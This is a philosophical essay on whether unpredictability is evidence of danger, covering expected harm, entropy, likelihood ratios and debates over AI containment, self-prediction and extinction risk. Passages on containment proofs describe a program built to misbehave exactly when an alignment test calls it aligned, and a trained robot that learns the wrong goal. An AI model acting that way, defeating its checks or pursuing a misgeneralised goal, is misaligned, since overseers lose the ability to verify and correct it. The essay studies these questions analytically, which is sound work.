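# Are Unpredictable Things Dangerous? Unpredictability, Prior Evidence of Danger and the Value of Prediction

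## What "dangerous" and "unpredictable" mean

Danger and unpredictability are separate properties, and a thing can have both, either or neither. A working clock is predictable and harmless. A comet known to be on course to hit the Earth is predictable and dangerous. The result of rolling a die to choose among six desserts is unpredictable and harmless. An old artillery shell that a farmer ploughs up is unpredictable and dangerous, because it may lie there for another century or explode at the next knock, and nobody looking at it can tell which.

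In everyday speech, calling a dog, a driver or a government unpredictable is usually a warning. Whether the warning is sound involves three questions about rational belief and decision. Does the mere fact that nobody can predict a thing give a reason to think it dangerous? If there is already reason to expect harm, does unpredictability make the expected harm worse? And is a prediction worth more when there is such a reason? In the last two questions, the reason must be independent evidence of danger, meaning that it does not rest on the thing's being unpredictable. The shell's explosive filling is such evidence, and there is none for the dessert die.

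### Danger as expected harm

Danger, for these purposes, is expected harm. List the harmful outcomes that a thing might bring about, give each a probability *p* and a figure *h* for how bad it would be, multiply, and add:

danger = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Take a boiler with one chance in a hundred of doing $1,000 of damage this year, and a garden hose with an even chance of doing $20 of damage:

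boiler: 0.01 × $1,000 = $10  
hose: 0.50 × $20 = $10

On this definition the two are equally dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes this quantity as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines and traces the usage to a 1975 American study of reactor accidents. But "risk" can also mean the unwanted event, its cause, or its probability alone, so "danger" is less ambiguous.

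Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called multiplying probability by damage misleading because it gives a rare disaster the same rating as a frequent nuisance, as it does with the boiler and the hose. They preferred to keep the whole list of what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. From the list they drew a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much, and they took the curve itself, not its average, to be the risk. The objection is fair, since a householder who could not pay a $1,000 bill has good reason to treat the boiler and the hose differently. But two such curves can cross, and then they do not settle which thing is more dangerous. The questions about unpredictability require that comparison, so a single figure suits them better, provided that we also track spread, which the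 figure leaves out and which is discussed below.

Even great uncertainty isn't dangerous unless one of the possible outcomes is harmful. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an heir who will get either $1 million or $2 million and is waiting for auditors to total the estate. He doesn't know how much he will get, but he is in no danger because either amount is a gain.

The probabilities in the formula depend on someone's evidence. Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in wasn't risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is always relative to an observer. Ordinary usage differs slightly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous, but she runs no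 risk of poisoning because the species has no poison. Either usage works as long as the observer stays the same throughout an argument. For questions about decisions, the suitable convention is to calculate expected harm from the decision-maker's evidence and to note when someone else knows more.

The grass snake example also shows the difference between "dangerous" and "not known to be safe". A walker who cannot tell one snake from another does not know that this one is safe, whether venomous snakes make up half of the snakes in the district or one in ten thousand. Yet the expected harm from the same bite is 5,000 times greater in the first case. "Not known to be safe" describes a gap in knowledge without quantifying it. Read strictly, it also covers nearly everything, because Kaplan and Garrick argue that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero.

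### Unpredictability

A thing is unpredictable when a given observer cannot say in advance, with confidence, what it will do. A claim of unpredictability means little until someone specifies the observer, the time span and the level of detail. An astronomer can follow a comet for months before it surprises people without telescopes. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather fairly well, but not the weather on a particular day next spring. Anyone can predict that 6,000 rolls of a fair die will give roughly 1,000 sixes, even though the result of the next roll is unpredictable.

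*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting where AI systems will succeed or fail, defines unpredictability relative to a family of predictors, their limits on computation, memory and data, how far ahead they must predict, and whether they must get single cases right or only averages. Each predictor states probabilities and is penalised by the distance between its forecast and the outcome. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast before every toss is a 0.7 probability of heads. If the penalty is the squared distance, that forecast still has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 per toss. A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because the forecast that it will fail is always right, so a predictable system is not necessarily a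 good one.

The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%, so a passenger who knew only the average could not tell them apart. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can foresee them. Another's depend on the fog. Predicting the failures of two more requires knowing both the road and the fog, and the failures of the remaining two follow no pattern that a simple rule can describe.

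Someone can understand perfectly how a die works and still be unable to predict a roll. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), who give this example in *Perceived System Predictability*, follow Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen in calling such uncertainty *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from chance in the process and more observations do not remove it. Uncertainty is *epistemic* when it comes from the observer's ignorance of something he could find out. Uncertainty about the shell is mostly epistemic, since its fuse is either sound or corroded through and an X-ray might show which. Uncertainty about the millionth decimal digit of pi is purely epistemic. The distinction is not sharp, because a die obeys the laws of mechanics, and a camera and a fast enough computer could perhaps track its tumble and predict the number. The chance in a die therefore depends partly on how coarsely people measure. In practice,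 uncertainty can be treated as epistemic if observations that the observer can actually make would reduce it.

We should also distinguish a process's moves, which are its single steps, from its outcome, which is where it ends up. Either can be predictable without the other. A casino can't predict one spin of the wheel, but it can predict its yearly takings fairly closely. A beginner at chess may have no idea what the champion will play next and no doubt about who will win. Similarly, many details of the climate can't be forecast, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no reasonable doubt about the main causes of human-made climate change or the general nature of the risks. Conversely, the rules of a court fix almost every step of a trial but leave the verdict open. Sometimes people even want unpredictable moves with a predictable outcome. In an example from *Predictable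 Artificial Intelligence*, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The wording should be original, perhaps surprising, but the company needs to predict whether the speech will keep to the outline, avoid giving offence and sell the product.

Sometimes the observer doesn't even know the probabilities. A roll of a fair die is unpredictable, but each face has a known chance of one in six. With a stranger's bent coin, the chance of heads might be 0.3 or 0.8. Decision theorists call this lack of known probabilities ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which reasonable people choose deliberately and by a definite rule, yet nobody can infer a meaningful set of probabilities from their choices. Ambiguity is a matter of degree and is nearly always present. According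 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probabilities, strictly speaking, are textbook dice and coins. For most purposes, an engineer can treat the failure rate of a component with a long service record as known, but not an expert's estimate for a new type of component. A forecaster may be able to say only that the chance of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

### Entropy and spread

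The usual measure of how unpredictable a set of possibilities is, once each has a probability, is entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out what happened. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The coin that lands heads 70% of the time has 0.88 bits, less than the fair coin because a guess of "heads" is right more often than not. A perfectly reliable clock has zero. Entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, so it doesn't measure how good or bad they would be.

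Spread is how widely the possible results scatter around their average. The common measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average, with each result weighted by its probability. The boiler and the hose had the same expected harm of $10, but the standard deviation is about $99.50 for the boiler and $10 for the hose. Entropy ranks them the other way round, with 0.08 bits for the boiler and 1 bit for the hose. The boiler has a 99% chance of doing no damage this year and a 1% chance of doing $1,000 of damage, while the hose is equally likely to do $20 of damage or none. So "more unpredictable" can mean higher entropy or wider spread, and the two can rank the same risks in opposite orders. Spread also needs results that are numbers, so six possible desserts have an entropy but no spread until somebody assigns a value to each.

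### How predictable a thing feels

Feeling able to predict something is different from being able to predict it. Schuff and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure the feeling. They asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most of them brought up predictability without prompting. One worker would not trust a system that behaved randomly unless it was "controlled random", as when a program picks from a set of pictures, much like the dessert die. Another 20 workers described how it feels to be able to predict such a system. The researchers used these answers and the theory of uncertainty to derive three facets of perceived predictability. The epistemic facet is the sense of having seen enough of the system, the aleatory facet is the sense that it behaves consistently, and the effective facet is the overall sense of being able to tell what it will do.

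The questionnaire began with 60 candidate statements, which were cut to 40 after six experts rated them and to 12 after a trial with 25 more people. Then 200 people looked at examples of a fictional classifier sorting coloured shapes into two classes and rated the 12 statements. There were five versions, which differed in how many examples they showed and how erratic the classifier was. Six statements were kept, two for each of the three facets of predictability. The ratings varied with the version, but ratings of the different facets were very similar. The correlations between facets ran from 0.88 to 0.90, and a single factor fitted the answers about as well as three. People may well have a single feeling of predictability rather than the three in the theory. The wording could also be partly responsible, since one of the two aleatory statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions",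 is hardly about chance.

A second study had 200 participants and used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw 20 of its classifications and then predicted how it would classify new sentences. For some participants, the researchers had added random noise to the program. The noise made their predictions clearly worse but had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the program. People who saw the important words in a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than people who saw the same information in a bar chart, but their predictions were no better. The simple correlation between felt predictability and correct prediction was only 0.05, although a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors found a moderate link.

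Each of the two noisy versions had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect on the feeling, and the program was far simpler than a modern language model. Even so, the study is a good reason not to rely on people's own reports of how predictable something is. The confidence in the definition of unpredictability has to be justified by the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

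Asking whether unpredictability is a reason to think something is dangerous means asking whether one fact is evidence for another. Probability theory has two terms that make this question precise. One is the prior, which is the probability of a claim before anyone counts the evidence under discussion. If one in every hundred mushrooms in a wood is poisonous, someone who picks one in the dark should give the claim "this is poisonous" a prior of 0.01.

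A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 90% of the poisonous mushrooms in the wood have a red cap, and 9% of the harmless ones do, a red cap has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of poison. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the new odds are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. Even fairly strong evidence therefore leaves a claim improbable if it was improbable enough to begin with. Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

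## Does unpredictability by itself show danger?

People rarely spell out the reasoning that takes them from "unpredictable" to "dangerous", but it goes roughly like this:

1. We cannot predict what X will do.
2. So we cannot rule out that X will do harm.
3. So X is dangerous.

Even line 2 does not always follow from line 1. If a host rolls a die to choose one of six desserts, nobody can predict the result, but the host can rule out harm if she knows that all six are safe to eat. Line 2 follows only if line 1 means that we cannot predict whether X will do harm, which is a much stronger claim than that we cannot predict the details.

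The step to line 3 is worse. If we cannot rule out harm, its probability is above zero, and so is the expected harm. But the same is true of an ordinary chair. To show that X is dangerous in a way that a chair is not, we need to know how likely harmful outcomes are and how bad they would be. The argument therefore needs another premise, such as "there is a large probability that X will do serious harm".

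With that premise added, the conclusion follows, but it would also follow without line 1. A bridge with a 40% chance of collapsing under the next lorry is dangerous because of that 40% chance, not because nobody can predict whether it will collapse. The missing premise can't be derived from line 1 alone by giving every possibility an equal chance and counting the harmful ones against the harmless, because the count would also be information about harm rather than unpredictability. The next section examines this method.

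### The same unpredictability with different amounts of harm

No measure of unpredictability based on probabilities alone can determine the chance of harm. If the possible outcomes of X have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, the entropy of X depends only on these numbers. The chance of harm is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes labelled harmful. This sum is 0 if no outcomes are labelled harmful and 1 if all of them are, but changing the labels leaves every *p*, and therefore the entropy, unchanged.

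In real life, we can change the labels by changing the guest. Suppose one of the six desserts contains peanuts, all six contain milk, and an allergic reaction leads to a $600 hospital bill. The roll of the die determines which dessert each guest eats.

| Guest | Entropy of the roll | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allergies | 2.58 bits | 0 | $0 |
| Allergic to peanuts | 2.58 bits | 1/6 | $100 |
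| Allergic to milk | 2.58 bits | 1 | $600 |

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures unpredictability by the average penalty of the best forecaster. Using this measure doesn't change the conclusion, because the penalty is the same whoever is eating. The best forecast gives each of the six desserts a probability of 1/6, so its average squared penalty is (5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)², or about 0.83.

Spread does depend on how good or bad the results are, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But spread doesn't show whether the results are gains or losses. An envelope equally likely to contain $0 or $200 has a standard deviation of $100, and so does an unopened bill equally likely to be for $0 or $200.

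This rules out a logical connection between unpredictability and danger, but not an empirical one. In some machines, for instance, erratic behaviour is a symptom of a fault. But we can know that only from experience of how often dangerous and harmless machines of that kind behave erratically.

If we cannot predict what X will do, we may be equally unable to rule out that it will do great good. An unlabelled bottle in a chemist's cellar might contain a poison or a cure. Anyone who infers that X is dangerous because we cannot rule out harm should also infer that X is beneficial because we cannot rule out a great benefit. X may be both, since danger counts only the harm, so this parallel doesn't show that the bottle is safe. But it means that being unable to rule out harm is not enough for us to decide whether to welcome X or avoid it. Someone who fears the poison more than she hopes for the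 cure must think that the poison is more likely or that its effects would be larger or harder to reverse, or else she is following a policy of caution, which needs its own defence.

### Predicting whether the outcome is acceptable

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2023) give the clearest defence of inferring danger from unpredictability, in an essay for a contest on AI risk held by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The essay is about AI systems much more intelligent than the people who build them. They argue that all research on AI safety tries to build systems whose outcomes belong to some *target set* of acceptable outcomes. The target set might contain every future in which humanity survives, only futures in which everyone lives in a permanent utopia, or every case in which the system doesn't lie to its operators. A *prediction algorithm* is any method for predicting whether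 running a given system will lead to outcomes in the target set. The *prediction problem* is to find such methods for future systems.

This is a better starting point than line 1 of the direct argument, because the target set already sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unpredictability in question is therefore about harm. A die that chooses dessert for a guest without allergies poses no prediction problem in this sense, because every outcome is in the target set. The authors agree that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. A system whose every output people could predict would be pointless.

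Their first claim is that the prediction problem comes before the better-known *alignment problem*, the problem of building AI systems whose values agree with our own. One might think that alignment makes prediction unnecessary: if we know that a system wants what we want, we needn't work out what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this depends on what a system's *utility function* is, meaning the function that ranks outcomes by how much the system values them. They consider three possibilities:

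- The utility function may be a summary of the system's behaviour, in the way that rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Then we can't know the function without already knowing how the system tends to behave.
- It may be something that the system learns in training. A robot that developers have trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may have learned to value solving labyrinths. Or it may have learned to value red floors, and start painting the ground as soon as it gets hold of red paint. To find out which, the developers need some way to predict what it will do outside the labyrinth.
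- It may be a feature that engineers build in directly. The authors grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they call the idea a technological fantasy. The developers of current systems specify only an error function for training to reduce, and knowing this function says little about what the trained system will do.

This is a convincing account of what it takes to *know* that a system is aligned, but a system can be aligned without anyone knowing it, just as an uninspected bridge may be sound. "Prediction" here includes any method for telling whether the outcomes will be acceptable, so tests, inspections of the system's internal workings and experience with similar systems would all count if they worked. The claim that prediction comes first therefore doesn't show that prediction is impossible. The paper's case for impossibility rests on an existing argument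 from the theory of computation and a new one about deliberation.

### The halting problem and the calculator

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This question is called the *halting problem*. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to prove that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

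Suppose such a harm test existed. Take any program P that affects nothing outside the computer, and write a new program that first runs P and then, if P ever stops, performs a harmful act. The new program does harm if and only if P stops, so we could find out whether P stops by applying the harm test to the new program. This would work for every such P and would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the harm test can't exist.

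*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version. Someone writes a program that runs a copy of an alignment test on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the test returns "aligned" and behaves well if it returns "misaligned", so the test is wrong in both cases.

These proofs don't depend on anything specific to harm. If we replace the harmful act with printing a recipe, the same reasoning shows that there is no general test for whether a program will ever print a recipe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves remark that the focus on safety makes no difference to the argument. The theorem therefore can't show that harm is likely. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any other program and that at least one of the operations available to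 it harms humans. They thus assume the capacity for harm, and the theorem adds only that no single test can predict every use of it.

Even as a result about prediction, the theorem is narrower than it sounds, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with a calculator. No general method can tell whether a program will behave like a calculator, because someone could write a program that does so only if some other program stops, yet reliable calculators exist. The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, including those built to defeat it, but an engineer only needs to know about one program, which she can choose and design herself.

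Jaime Sevilla and John Burden had made the same reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. They compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues would not deny this, since they point out that Turing's result leaves room to predict that some programs will halt, though not to do so for every program.

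Engineers can also design systems to be predictable. Melo and colleagues describe how to build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by starting with a few components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation on an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs, so in principle a tester could check them all. That means about a million checks for 20 bits, but no computer could finish the checks for 1,024 bits, which is enough for a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots. It takes less computation to run each output through a filter that replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The guarantee then covers every input, but only if the system always stops and someone has defined "unacceptable" in a form that a computer can check. The researchers regard that definition as the main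 practical difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can disappear when a developer runs a model in a loop to make an agent that acts repeatedly, unless something forces the loop to end.

There is some dispute about whether a general harm test is impossible. The impossibility is usually taken as a case of Rice's theorem of 1953, on which no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others lack it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, developed a different formalism for the traits of machines and concluded that Rice's theorem cannot settle in general whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. If Fox is right, a general test for whether machines are moral or contained is not necessarily impossible, but the calculator reply does not depend on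 his being right.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the calculator reply, but they think advanced AI differs from calculators because a highly intelligent system can plausibly run any program, at least if it can store data in its surroundings. They cite a result that large language models with added memory already can. They argue that, strictly speaking, nobody can show that such a system is safe, and that the burden of proof is on those who say it is.

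This inference is too quick, because a system that can run any program may run only predictable ones. Apart from its memory limits, an ordinary laptop can run any program too, but we can predict its answers while it is running a calculator. Sevilla and Burden point out that anyone with paper, a pencil and enough discipline could carry out any program by hand, but people choose what to work on for reasons, so we hardly call them unpredictable in principle. The theorem becomes a problem when a system's harmful behaviour depends on the result of some arbitrary program, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say when they explain which systems the proof doesn't cover.

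Complex programs can still be hard to predict in practice. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a Turing machine that has only five internal states and starts with a blank tape, yet runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Sevilla and Burden call the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk. But the size of the risk depends on the program and what it controls. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter. They write that a test for harm would at best have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive".

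### Can an intelligent system predict itself?

Since some systems are predictable even though no general test exists, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that there can't be a prediction algorithm even for one particular system, if it is intelligent enough. Their *self-prediction argument* has two premises:

1. An intelligent system can never predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out.
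2. If a safety-prediction algorithm works for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can run it too, and so predict with certainty the outcome of any deliberation that affects how likely its behaviour is to lead outside the target set.

From these they conclude that there can be no such algorithm.

*Deliberation* here means weighing reasons for and against a belief or an action, and *predicting* its result means knowing the result before weighing them. The authors have no proof of premise 1. They appeal to the intuition that a result which depends on weighing the reasons isn't available until someone has weighed them. This is compatible with determinism. An observer who knew enough about a man's brain might work out whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but the calculation would be much longer than the man's own deliberation, so it wouldn't be a short cut. The authors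 think the intuition more likely comes from the structure of reasoning itself than from a quirk of human minds, though they admit that this is hard to establish.

Premise 2 depends on three claims: that a prediction algorithm for the system would cover the relevant deliberations, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a safety-prediction algorithm must be simpler than the system whose behaviour it predicts. If we had a simple and certain test of whether a machine would decide to hurt people, the machine could run the test on itself and learn its decision without deliberating, which is impossible according to premise 1.

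One way out is to make a machine that can't run its own safety test, perhaps by preventing it from learning its own source code. The authors have no idea how to do this for a system flexible enough to be generally intelligent. Another is to use a test more complex than the machine, as the observer does in their example of the man choosing his dinner. That example shows why the requirement of simplicity matters so much. They worry that a test this complex might itself be an intelligent system whose behaviour would have to be predicted by another test, and so on. They recognise that a predictor could be complex without being intelligent, but regard this as speculation.

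A more basic difficulty is that premise 1 is plausible for the particular result of a deliberation, but much less plausible for whether the result will fall inside some broad set. A chess player who hasn't yet thought about her position doesn't know which move she will make, but she can be practically certain that it will be legal. If a chess program has a filter that blocks illegal moves, like the one Melo and colleagues describe, anyone who knows about the filter can be sure before deliberation begins that the move will be legal. A program with information about its own filter can predict this too. Safety means staying inside a set, so the argument works only if premise 1 is true of such sets, and it is false of the set of legal chess moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could fairly answer that nobody knows how to build a filter for "humanity survives", but that would be a claim about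 present engineering, and the argument was meant to rest on the nature of deliberation.

The paper also makes a major concession about safety that is highly probable rather than certain. To cover that case, Premise 1 would have to say that no intelligent system can predict the results of its deliberation even with high probability. The paper rejects this as implausible because people make such predictions all the time. For example, one author can be fairly confident, without thinking about it in detail, that he won't have ice cream for dinner. The paper concludes that *provably* safe AI seems impossible, but that the argument does not cover methods that give probabilities.

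We need probabilities to calculate danger. Suppose one machine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and another has an even chance of causing the same disaster. Neither is provably safe, yet the second is 500,000 times as dangerous.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still distrust probabilistic methods for two reasons. With stakes this high, they want predictions that provably fall within a stated margin of error, and they know of no method that offers this for generally intelligent systems. They also cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which they take to imply that anything controlling a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and we might need to predict its behavior just as much. They present this only as an initial case, and it is hard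 to assess without knowing what the controller has to control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by tracking the temperature, not the movement of every molecule. Both reasons concern how well we could estimate the probability of harm, not whether that probability is high.

### From "unpredictable" to "unsafe"

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that complex thought can't be predicted by simple means. They infer that research likely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, would be "intrinsically unpredictable and thus intrinsically unsafe". Whether unpredictable research is therefore unsafe depends on what "unsafe" means. They later explain that an advanced AI that turned out to be no threat after its release still wouldn't have been safe in the required sense unless people had known this beforehand. They likewise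 call AI research "potentially dangerous" when we don't know that it is safe.

On this definition the inference is sound, because if nobody can predict whether a system's outcomes will be acceptable, then nobody knows that they will be. But this conclusion is about our knowledge and, as with the walker's unidentified snake, it holds whether harm is rare or common. "Unsafe" ordinarily suggests that harm is fairly likely, and nothing in the argument supports that.

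The authors partly recognise this. They decline to give any probability of a catastrophe from AGI, because they think we can't know how systems more intelligent than us will behave. Yet they also think that their argument makes a catastrophe more likely, because it suggests that current work on alignment will do little to prevent one. They are partly right. Suppose that only unaligned systems do harm, and that someone persuaded by the essay raises her estimate of the chance that alignment will fail from 40% to 70%. If she already thinks that an unaligned system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, her overall estimate rises from 20% to 35%. If she puts that chance at 1%, her overall estimate rises from 0.4% to 0.7%. Her estimate becomes 1.75 times what it was in both cases, but the argument about prediction gives her no reason to start from 50% rather than 1%.

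Kuhn later restated the case in a shorter post, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that being able to make fire doesn't mean people should make as much of it as possible, and that we should be willing to consider that AGI is inherently unsafe and that nobody should ever develop it. A commenter, shminux, agreed that people can analyse very few algorithms without running them. But he objected that calling AGI "inherently unsafe", rather than "inherently unpredictable", relied on a definition of safety that Kuhn hadn't stated. The conclusion would follow, he said, if safe systems were "measure zero" among all possible superintelligent AIs, meaning that their share was zero, like a single point's share of a dartboard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds something like this view, but shminux thought that people often took it on faith and that, as far as he knew, nobody had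 formalised it, let alone proved it.

This restates the direct argument's missing premise in more technical language. To get from "we cannot tell what this system will do" to "this system will probably do harm", we need to say which systems count as safe and how likely this one is to be among them.

Kuhn answered that he didn't need Yudkowsky's view. He relied on what he called a much weaker and simpler one, that an AGI is dangerous if we don't know its utility function, and he found it hard to see any convincing reason to think this false. He said that Yudkowsky takes disaster to be the default, while he himself assumed only that ignorance makes it rational to err on the side of caution. The first part of this answer repeats the inference that shminux had questioned. We can be ignorant of a utility function whether nearly all the candidates are harmless or nearly all are deadly. The appeal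 to caution concerns how to act when we don't know how dangerous something is, so even if it is right, it gives us no evidence that the thing is dangerous.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum conceded more in the same discussion. He wrote that the part of their case about prediction suggests that alignment is much harder than one might think, but doesn't show how likely disaster is by default. To know that, we would need to know what range of systems we will be drawing from when we develop AGI and, as shminux had pointed out, have a definition of which systems in that range are safe. Another commenter asked whether the claim was that AGI can't be guaranteed to be safe, which would be nothing new, or that it is guaranteed to destroy what people care about. Kuhn replied that nothing in the argument showed the latter.

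### When harm itself is unpredictable

Part of the direct argument is correct. If we can't predict whether X will do harm, then we can't give harm a probability of zero, and nobody can honestly assure us that X is safe. This doesn't apply to the guest without allergies, who is unsure only about which dessert will be served.

But entropy doesn't measure how dangerous X is. For the guest who is allergic to peanuts, the chance of a reaction is 1/6, so the question "Will I have a reaction?" has an entropy of 0.65 bits. For a guest who is allergic to something in five of the six desserts, the chance is 5/6 and the expected harm is five times as great, but the entropy is the same. The guest who is allergic to milk is in the most danger because she is certain to have a reaction, and for her the entropy is zero.

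We can calculate a minimum expected harm if we specify how confident a prediction has to be. Suppose it needs a probability of at least 95%. Someone who can estimate the chance of a $600 reaction, but can't confidently predict whether it will happen, must put that chance between 5% and 95%. The expected harm is therefore between $30 and $570. If the standard is certainty, as in the self-prediction argument, the expected harm can be anything above $0 and below $600. The $30 minimum is useful, but it comes from a claim about harm that itself needs evidence. A visitor who says she can't be 95% sure that a dog won't bite has already put the chance of a bite above 5%, and we can ask her why. She has a good answer if she has seen it bite two of its last ten visitors, but if she only means that she has never met the dog, she hasn't yet given a reason to choose 5% rather than one in a thousand.

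## Does unpredictability by itself show safety?

Someone who has never met a dog may also make the opposite mistake. Nobody can tell her what the dog will do, so she sees no reason to think it will bite, and she reaches out to stroke it. She assumes the chance of harm is small without estimating it, just as the direct argument for danger assumes it is large.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology. Nobody had any real idea what the printing press would change when it appeared, and he thinks the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. He says the press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have had a part in Europe's wars of religion. Still, he says, anyone replaying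 history would choose to have it. He expects AI to do much more good than harm too, although he thinks the total harm will be high.

Cowen therefore declines to argue point by point with people who predict that AI will kill everyone. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and human extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also distrusts the way people come to expect extinction. Because destroying is easier than creating, people who imagine the future from scratch find it easier to describe how everything ends than how it holds together, and they grow more pessimistic the longer they argue. Cowen says their "inner Hayekian" should pull them back at some point. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among its members, so no single mind can gather enough of it to plan the whole. Cowen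 is especially wary of arguments with nine parts and eight new concepts.

He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the long calm in American life is ending anyway and he sees no prospect of an international agreement on AI. If upheaval is coming regardless, he thinks people should at least get some benefit from it. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. This part of his case compares options, so it could be right even if the risk were large. But the comparison requires some idea of where each option leads, which someone radically uncertain about the outcomes wouldn't have.

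The historical examples show that people can fail to foresee a technology's effects and still benefit from it, but not that unforeseeable technologies usually turn out well. To show that, we would need a count that included the failures, and any reassurance would then come from that count rather than from the unpredictability itself.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to inferring this from uncertainty. He said the inference would be bad even if AI never did anything wrong. He gave the example of astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long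 alien starship on its way to Earth. Few situations could be less predictable, but that would be no reason to stop worrying.

Alexander wasn't sure how Cowen got from uncertainty to "distant possibility", so he tried three reconstructions. One starts from a low base rate: things of a given kind have rarely or never killed off humanity. We would then need strong evidence to expect extinction, and our uncertainty means we don't have it. This reasoning is valid, since weak evidence leaves an improbable claim improbable. But the reassurance comes from the low base rate, and somebody has to show that it applies. We have no record of what starships do to the planets they approach, or of what happens after a species builds machines more intelligent than itself.

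Another reconstruction treats extinction as one of many equally likely futures, so if there are 100 of them, its chance is 1%. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. They might also be long dead, or thrive at 800°F and be on their way to colonise Venus. By this reasoning, anyone who can think of 200 such stories can cut the chance of extinction to 0.5% without learning anything about the ship. Alexander objects that the stories are neither equally likely nor equally specific. A story in which the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years shouldn't count for as much as "the aliens want to study us".

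This reconstruction fits Cowen's words best. Another problem with it is that many scenarios could end in extinction, even though he is right that any sufficiently detailed scenario is unlikely. Suppose we divide the future into 100 detailed scenarios with a probability of 1% each. If 30 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 30%, even though every scenario is a distant possibility.

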